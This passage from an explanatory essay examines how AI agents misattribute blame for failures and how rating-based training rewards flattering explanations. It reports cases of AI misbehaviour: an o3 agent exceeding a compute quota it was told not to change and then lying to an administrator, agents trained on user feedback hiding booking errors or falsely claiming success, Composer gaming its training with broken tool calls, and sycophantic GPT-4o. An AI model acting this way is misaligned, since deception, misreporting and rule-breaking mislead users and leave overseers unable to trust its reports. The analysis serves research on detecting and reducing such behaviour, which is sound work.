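An agent can give a false explanation because it does not know the true one. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well models find the cause of a failure. It contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

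Part of the difficulty was missing information. Arslan cites a newer benchmark by Mengzhuo Chen and colleagues that provides the full record of each run instead of only what the agents wrote, and reports gains of up to 76 percent from the extra detail. A user like the mother has much less information than either benchmark provides, as does any model that reads only the closing message.

Arslan tested how well a model can locate a fault from agents' own reports. Six agents each handled one step of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and filed a report. In half the runs, Arslan planted a fault in one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. An agent that detected a problem could name the step where the problem seemed to have started. A different model, the auditor, then had to identify where the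 fault had entered.

When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the auditor found the right step 26.0 percent of the time from their reports and 63.9 percent of the time from the original documents. Always naming the same step would have been right 20 percent of the time. When it worked from the reports, the auditor mostly repeated what the agents suspected, so in runs where no agent had named the right step, its accuracy was 4.1 percent, compared with 60.3 percent from the documents.

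Arslan then deleted one line from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the observations in place. Where the agents had been wrong, accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. Where they had been right, it fell from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. For this auditor and these agents, deleting the line therefore helps if the agents' suspicions are wrong more than about 26 percent of the time, since

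0.26 × 41.2 ≈ 0.74 × 14.7

More capable auditors also followed the agents' suspicions. In a smaller sample of runs where those suspicions were wrong, deleting the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0 to 28.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5 to 52.5 percent. In a second setting, where the agents built and tested software, deleting the line helped even more when the agents were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

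A company might use a second model to check whether its booking agent's closing messages are accurate. If that model receives "the storm caused you to miss your flight" along with the facts, it may well rate the message accurate. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the second model. For the missed flight, the company would give that model the booking record, including the £60 alternative, before the agent's explanation.

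### Mistakes that resemble excuses

Arslan's agents also seemed to protect themselves. In runs where a different company owned each step, agents on GPT-4.1 mini correctly located 37.2 percent of faults caused by another company, but only 6.1 percent of those caused by their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8 and 18.5 percent. From these numbers alone, one could reasonably conclude that the agents were covering for their employers.

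The agents' position in the chain explained the difference. An agent at the faulty step finds the fault in the material it receives, so it tends to assume the fault came from an earlier step. Arslan checked this with runs in which one company owned all six steps, so the agents had no other company to blame. Accuracy among agents one step after the fault still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent, depending on where the fault was. For agents at the same position, accuracy was similar whether one company or three owned the chain.

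GPT-4.1 mini also had a fixed answer when records were missing, naming the first step in 95 percent of such cases. An agent with this habit would look honest if it handled the first step itself and evasive if it handled a later one. A booking agent that always blames the airline could likewise be giving a fixed answer rather than making an excuse. To find out, researchers would need to include cases in which the airline did nothing wrong and check whether the agent blames it as often when the agent is also blameless as when the agent is at fault.

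Accuracy alone can't settle the matter. Suppose an agent fails 100 times, and half of the failures are its own fault.

| | Own failures it admits (of 50) | Other failures it wrongly accepts (of 50) | Correct explanations (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that makes mistakes | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Agent that makes excuses | 20 | 0 | 70 |

Two agents can both explain failures correctly 70 percent of the time, even though one accepts blame for 50 failures and the other for only 20. A self-serving agent's errors mostly favour itself, while a merely inaccurate agent errs in both directions. Finding a self-serving bias doesn't prove that reward caused it, so researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on ratings. Reward is a more likely cause if the bias is stronger for claims that raters can't check.

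Some errors in agents' explanations shift blame from the user to the agent. In *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), users gave agents plausible but wrong advice along with a task. On one benchmark, this lowered the share of tasks an agent solved by up to 46.7 percent. When a user wrongly suggested changing a part of a program called "stack", one agent presented the idea as its own in its reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it acts or answers: "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself."

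An agent could have come up with the same bad idea on its own, so Wu and colleagues compared these runs with runs of the same coding tasks without the advice. The proportion of statements in which agents presented the bad idea as their own more than doubled when users had suggested it. This finding depends on another model's judgment of which statements matched the advice, and the statements came from the agents' notes, which users may never see. But if an agent also presented the user's idea as its own in its closing message, it would accept blame for the user's mistake, and the user would probably repeat it.

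XYEval also reports failures that ignorance can't explain. In simulated customer service conversations, agents recognised in their reasoning that the user's idea was wrong or broke a rule in an average of 92.1 percent of runs. Yet in 23 to 34 percent of those runs, depending on the model, they didn't tell the user. This fell to between 15 and 26 percent when the simulated user insisted on a full explanation before giving up the idea, and to between 8 and 10 percent when the agents were warned to expect such a user. The agents were evidently able to voice their disagreement, but often didn't unless prompted.

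This resembles the booking agent's silence about the £60 connection. If an agent's reasoning is a faithful record, comparing it with the agent's message can therefore show whether the agent left out a fact or didn't know it, but not why it left the fact out. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that RLHF rewards agreement with users, but they did not train any models to test whether that caused the silence.

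### False accounts in transcripts

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended these claims when users challenged them. It also claimed to have a laptop. A user who believes that the model ran a program on its laptop will trust the result more and be less likely to blame the model if the result is wrong.

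But an invented action isn't necessarily a calculated lie. Suppose a model writes that it spent an afternoon on a task it finished in 36 seconds. The claim has no advantage, since most users would prefer the faster answer. But a person might truthfully say the same thing, so a model that imitates people's writing could produce the claim without being rewarded for it. The claim about the laptop is harder to classify, because people who write about programs do often run them on a laptop, but the claim could also have impressed the people who judged the model's answers during training.

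OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on tests of the two models, describes an agent that lied, apparently to hide what it had done. In one test, Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, gave the agent 100 computing credits for an urgent experiment that needed more, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota of a second agent under its control to 500 and had that agent run the experiment. When an administrator asked about the unusual computing use, the first agent replied that it had stayed within the original limit, and invented another reason for the experiment's success.

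The agent had changed the quota itself, so an honest mistake is unlikely. Its explanation hid the broken rule and gave it credit for a success it had not achieved within the rules. However, the model in Apollo's tests receives a goal and strong urging to pursue it. The case shows that the model could invent a cause when the truth would have led to trouble, but not whether training had made such inventions more likely or how often they happened in ordinary use.

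Both cases are from 2025, and OpenAI no longer offers o3 in its products. Later measurements suggest that newer models are more honest in some respects. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false, which separates dishonesty from ignorance. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models readily lied under pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations* presents results from the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model's honesty rate on MASK was 95.4 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

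In another test from the same system card, Mythos Preview rejected false premises in users' questions 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for Opus 4.6. That skill would help an agent tell a user that her request was based on a mistake. A third test in the card checks whether a model claims to have tools it wasn't given, much as o3 claimed to have a laptop. But a model could do well on all three tests and still give a selective account of its own failure.

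Records of real work come closer to measuring that. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the part of Anthropic's June 2026 system card on how Claude Mythos 5 failed in the company's own daily use. It covers 886 sessions and six recurring kinds of failure. The failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. If an agent guesses why a task failed and states the guess as fact, its explanation may be wrong without favouring anyone. To see whether such guesses favour the agent, someone would have to compare them with the true causes, as in the example of the two agents that were both right 70 percent of the time.

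Reports on Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model from 2026, are more encouraging. The review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* finds its honesty improved quite a bit, and Anthropic reported that it made fewer misleading claims to have completed a task. But Anthropic acknowledged that none of its evaluations specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model does whatever it expects will score well. A model that stopped falsely claiming success because graders catch such claims could still give false reasons for a failure when graders have no record to check.

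## What training on people's ratings teaches a model

Several research groups have trained models on ratings and checked how the models' statements changed. Most used simulated users, because collecting new ratings from real people after every round of training is slow and expensive. In the training experiments below, the researchers didn't ask users how much credit or blame the agent deserved, but the results show what a model does when its reward depends on what a user believes.

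### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues developed hindsight feedback to fix a weakness of ordinary RLHF. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make the prediction too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing advice. If U is the total benefit the user gets from whatever happens next,

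foresight value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given a simulation of events that ignores what the agent claimed

Suppose a family's trip includes a 50-minute connection that fails one time in five, and the trip is worth +1 if they make the connection and −1 if they don't. The average benefit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Before the mother pays, the agent tells her that hardly anyone misses this connection, and she comes to believe it fails one time in twenty. Her foresight value, the average benefit she expects, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so an agent rewarded on it gains 0.3 without improving the trip. With hindsight feedback, a second model simulates the journey without reading the agent's promise. The connection still fails in one simulation in five, so the average stays at 0.6. The simulation may misjudge the risk, but the agent can't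 increase that error by sounding confident.

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. The customer chooses among three options and needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

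A large language model, playing the customer, visited two shops at a time and chose the one with better service, either right after the conversation or after learning about its purchase. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train a small model, Llama-2-7B, with two standard methods. PPO uses a reward model, as described earlier for RLHF, and DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

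| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell to −0.71. At that level, at least 71 percent of the simulated customers had bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet nearly all the customers were very satisfied with the service. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. This did not require a very accurate simulation, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

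Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of the newer Llama-3-8B with the 200 people whose ratings appeared earlier. Average utility was −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the other. With the first chatbot, 64 percent of people regretted their decision, compared with 23 percent with the second. But people rated the two almost equally before the outcome, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

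In this study, simulated customers gave the feedback used in training, and people judged the finished models. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. This suggests that simulated customers choose shops much as people do, but nobody checked whether they also assign blame as people do.

### What hindsight leaves open

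Liang and colleagues did not study attribution, so we can only infer how hindsight feedback would affect it. In their shop, the customer can be almost certain what caused the outcome, because she can check the product against what the chatbot promised. The chatbot also says nothing after the purchase, whereas the booking agent writes to the mother once she is stranded.

In the rating model, 3 + 2ya, a user with hindsight learns y, whether the task succeeded, but not a, the agent's share in that outcome. The model is already built on the assumption that users know the outcome, so hindsight feedback would leave the whole 0.4-star gain from rewording in place. Even if an agent can no longer raise its ratings with an overly optimistic forecast, it can still do so with a flattering explanation of what happened.

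Seeing further ahead wouldn't change this. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback gets closer to that of an all-seeing evaluator as the number of simulated steps, N, grows. The remaining error in comparing two courses of events is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 with no simulated steps to about 0.05 with 50. But the proof concerns how much the user benefited. The mother could follow the consequences of her missed flight for a year and still not know who caused it.

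She also can't see what would have happened otherwise. Liang and colleagues give an example in which this misled a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said the $950 one was the only option. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain. The utility was still only 0.81, because the customer had overpaid by $180.

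The £60 connection is a similar case. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", in which the evaluator gets the full information, and report that it aligned satisfaction with utility. A booking company could approximate this by showing raters the itineraries the agent passed over. Raters would then know about the agent's silence, though they would still have to weigh it against the storm when assigning blame.

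### Avoiding the bad score

A model has already deceived simulated users about a failed booking during training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these users. In one task, a user asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the agent mentioned it.

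Within a few rounds of training, the agent stopped admitting the error. It sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes asked for more details as if it had not tried yet. It also tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

The remark about the weather comes close to shifting blame. The user has no ticket because the tool failed, but if she gives up on the trip, she will probably think the weather was the reason. Williams and colleagues measured how often the agent mentioned the error, lied or discouraged the booking. They did not ask whom users held responsible, and the users were simulated, so their answers might not have told us much about people.

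Hindsight feedback should deter the lie, because a traveller without a ticket finds out at the airport. It would do less to stop the agent from discouraging travel, because someone who stays at home never sees a trip go wrong. Liang and colleagues' study has the same gap, because people who bought nothing received no further information before they rated the chatbot again.

Williams and colleagues also tried to remove the deception by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the agent from learning to lie about success, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead. If a filter catches false accounts of a failure, an agent could similarly learn to give selective ones, which are harder to recognise.

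In another task, the model acted as a therapist, and some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. A booking agent might similarly make excuses only to customers who never check their booking records, and its average honesty would then look excellent.

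The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before it answered. The notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although the training included no notes. So a developer who finds no plan to shift blame in an agent's reasoning can't conclude that its message was fair.

The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so these experiments show how training responds to such users but don't measure how common they are. Cursor provides some evidence from a real product. Besides the clarifying questions described earlier, it reports a second way its coding model Composer avoided bad scores. Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

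Composer's broken calls kept the failure out of the training data without having to persuade anyone. A booking agent could do the same by passing difficult trips to a human colleague just before they went wrong, so that the customer rated the colleague. A study of closing messages alone would miss this.

### A disputed study with human evaluators

Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as evidence that ordinary RLHF makes real people worse at judging a model's output. In it, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often each group judged wrongly.

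| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model built on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with quotations chosen to support them.

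These figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. Carroll also co-led the study with the failed bookings, so at least one of the critics thinks the general worry has some basis.

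They reran only one experiment, so the others are unconfirmed but not refuted. The evaluators judged whether an answer was correct, and nobody asked them about credit or blame. Liang and colleagues' study of shoppers is better evidence that feedback can train a chatbot to mislead real people, although the feedback came from simulated customers.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

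The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode is weaker evidence about ratings than an experiment that changed only that reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes the effect of user feedback only as likely.

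Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the model. A trial that measures only approval can't show whether a model wins that approval in the wrong way, so it would also miss the problem with an agent whose excuses people liked.

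OpenAI reported no measure of whom users credited or blamed. Flattery overlaps with giving credit away, which the rating model predicts an agent will do when users rate their satisfaction. But telling a user that her idea is brilliant can improve her mood without changing her view of who caused an outcome, and a thumbs-up could reflect either effect.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that pleases users at first but disappoints them later. It would help less with excuses, because a customer who blames the storm for her missed flight may stay satisfied with the agent for years.

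### An experiment that would measure attribution

A direct test needs a task in which researchers control luck and know what each party contributed. This could be a travel game in which the participant sets a budget, the agent chooses an itinerary and the computer draws the delays at random.

Mixed cases like the missed flight have no agreed true shares of responsibility, so the game should also include rounds in which only one factor affects the outcome. In some rounds, the agent chooses between a safe and an unsafe itinerary at the same price, and the delay makes no difference. In others, only one itinerary fits the participant's budget, and a higher budget would have bought a safe one. In the rest, every itinerary is the same and a coin toss decides the outcome. An agent that claims credit for the coin toss is wrong under any reasonable rule for dividing responsibility.

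After each outcome, the agent may comment before the participant rates it. The researchers would compare three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy trains on ratings that people give after reading its comment.
2. The second trains on ratings that people give after seeing the outcome but before reading the comment.
3. The third has no further training.

If the first copy's comments favour it more than the second copy's comments favour the second, the chance to influence ratings is probably why. If all three make the same excuses, they probably learned them from human writing.

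Participants would divide 100 points of responsibility among the agent, themselves and chance. Separately, they would say how much credit or blame the agent deserves and rate the agent from one to five. Asking about causes may change people's ratings, so half should give the rating first. Some should see no comment from the agent, to show how people divide responsibility unprompted. Giving some participants access to the full record would show whether the agent makes excuses mostly when nobody can check them.

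The experiment need not be enormous. The change of verb in the Super Bowl story moved Timberlake's share of the blame by about 8 points out of 100. If participants' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the experiment needs about

16 × (25 / 8)² ≈ 156

people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Collecting enough real ratings to train the models would cost far more. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but the researchers would first have to show that they assign blame the way people do.

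People may also have no settled view of the agent's share of credit or blame until someone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF don't reflect stable preferences. In their analysis of two existing datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6 percent of prompts. They recommend repeating some questions in later sessions, varying the wording and randomising the order. The same checks would show whether a rating such as "the agent was 40 percent responsible" reflects an actual opinion or was entered only because the question required a number.

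The rating model would be in doubt if comments changed ratings without changing the shares, as in the experiment with Zhang's healthcare robot. It would also be in doubt if comments changed the shares but training didn't make the first copy's comments more self-serving. In that case, the incentive might exist but be too weak to matter compared with everything else that affects a rating.

### Asking two questions instead of one

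Developers can change how they reward agents before that experiment is done. The simplest change would be to ask users two separate questions, whether the trip went well and how much the agent had to do with that. But if developers then combine the answers into one score, the agent can gain as much as before, because its message still influences the second answer.

The separate answer is more useful as a warning. Suppose customers who receive the closing message put the agent's share of failures at 0.3, while a randomly chosen group who don't receive it put it at 0.5. The developer then knows that the message shifts blame away from the agent, but not which figure is right.

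The developer could also ignore the second answer and reward only the outcome, so the agent's score would depend only on how often it succeeds, regardless of what it writes. But the agent would then be penalized even when a storm or a bad instruction caused the failure. It might respond by avoiding risky requests, much as Composer avoided risky edits. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right about unstable answers, an extra question could also add noise as well as information.

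### Comparing similar trips

The informativeness principle suggests correcting for luck instead of ignoring it. In the earlier example of careful and careless booking agents, on average 15 percent of families miss their connection in clear weather and 65 percent miss it in a storm. The developer can score each trip as 1 if the family makes the connection and 0 if they miss it, then subtract the average score for that weather.

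| | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Family makes the connection | 1 − 0.85 = +0.15 | 1 − 0.35 = +0.65 |
| Family misses it | 0 − 0.85 = −0.85 | 0 − 0.35 = −0.35 |

Missing a flight in a storm now lowers the agent's score much less than missing one on a clear day, even if the agent doesn't mention the storm. The average gap between careful and careless agents stays at 0.18, but with less random variation around it, so a developer would need about a fifth fewer trips to tell the two apart.

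The evidence for this method comes mostly from people, such as the investors who discounted excuses when a company's rivals had done well. The method depends on finding similar trips and on weather data that doesn't come from the agent. Even more important, the developer should include comparison trips that other agents or people booked. If the same agent booked all of them and always picks short connections, that bad habit becomes part of the average and every copy of the agent looks normal.

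### Keeping the explanation from the rater

An agent can't improve its rating with an explanation that the rater hasn't read yet. The simplest safeguard is to change only the order of events, so that the app tells the mother that she missed her connection, asks for a rating and then shows the agent's message. The agent could still prepare its excuse during the booking, and the mother's existing biases would still affect her rating.

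Alternatively, the company could give the booking record to an independent rater who never sees the message. Liang and colleagues' simulation offers some support for this, since it keeps the agent's claims out of the predicted outcome. But withholding the message could also make ratings worse, because removing agents' conclusions helped Arslan's auditors when the conclusions were wrong and hurt them when the conclusions were right. An independent rater also costs money and doesn't know what the trip was like. If the rater is another model, it may miss subtle problems, as the filter in the booking experiment did.

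Both versions also leave the message itself unrewarded, so the agent would have no reason either to make excuses or to tell the mother clearly what went wrong. The developer would need a separate way to reward good explanations.

### Paying for honesty separately

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess. When asked, the model reports any instructions or policies it broke while writing its last answer. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, members of the team say they reward the confession only for honesty, and that admitting misbehavior doesn't reduce the model's reward for the original answer. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in, and hypothesize that the training will make confessions as honest as possible.

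In the rating model, suppose the agent blames the storm and gets 2.4 stars instead of 2.0. Under this arrangement, it then confesses to the developer that it withheld the £60 connection and receives a reward h for honesty, for a total of 2.4 + h. The agent therefore has a reason to confess, but it still has a reason to blame the storm, because it keeps the extra 0.4 stars. The agent confesses only to the developer, so the mother remains misled.

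If the developer showed her the confession before she rated the agent, her rating would fall back to 2.0 or lower. The agent would then gain by confessing only if h was greater than 0.4. Showing her the confession after she rated the agent would avoid that problem, though she might remember it on her next trip.

A confession also covers only the instructions the agent broke, not its share of responsibility for the failure. If no one had told the agent to mention safer connections, it could truthfully report that it had broken no rules. The developer would have to ask directly what the agent knew, what it left out and what else contributed to the failure.

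Someone or something must then judge whether the answer is honest. This is feasible when a record shows the true cause, as in Li and colleagues' training against actor-observer asymmetry, but many failures leave no such record. The judge must also penalise false admissions as heavily as false denials, or the agent could earn its honesty reward by admitting fault for every failure.
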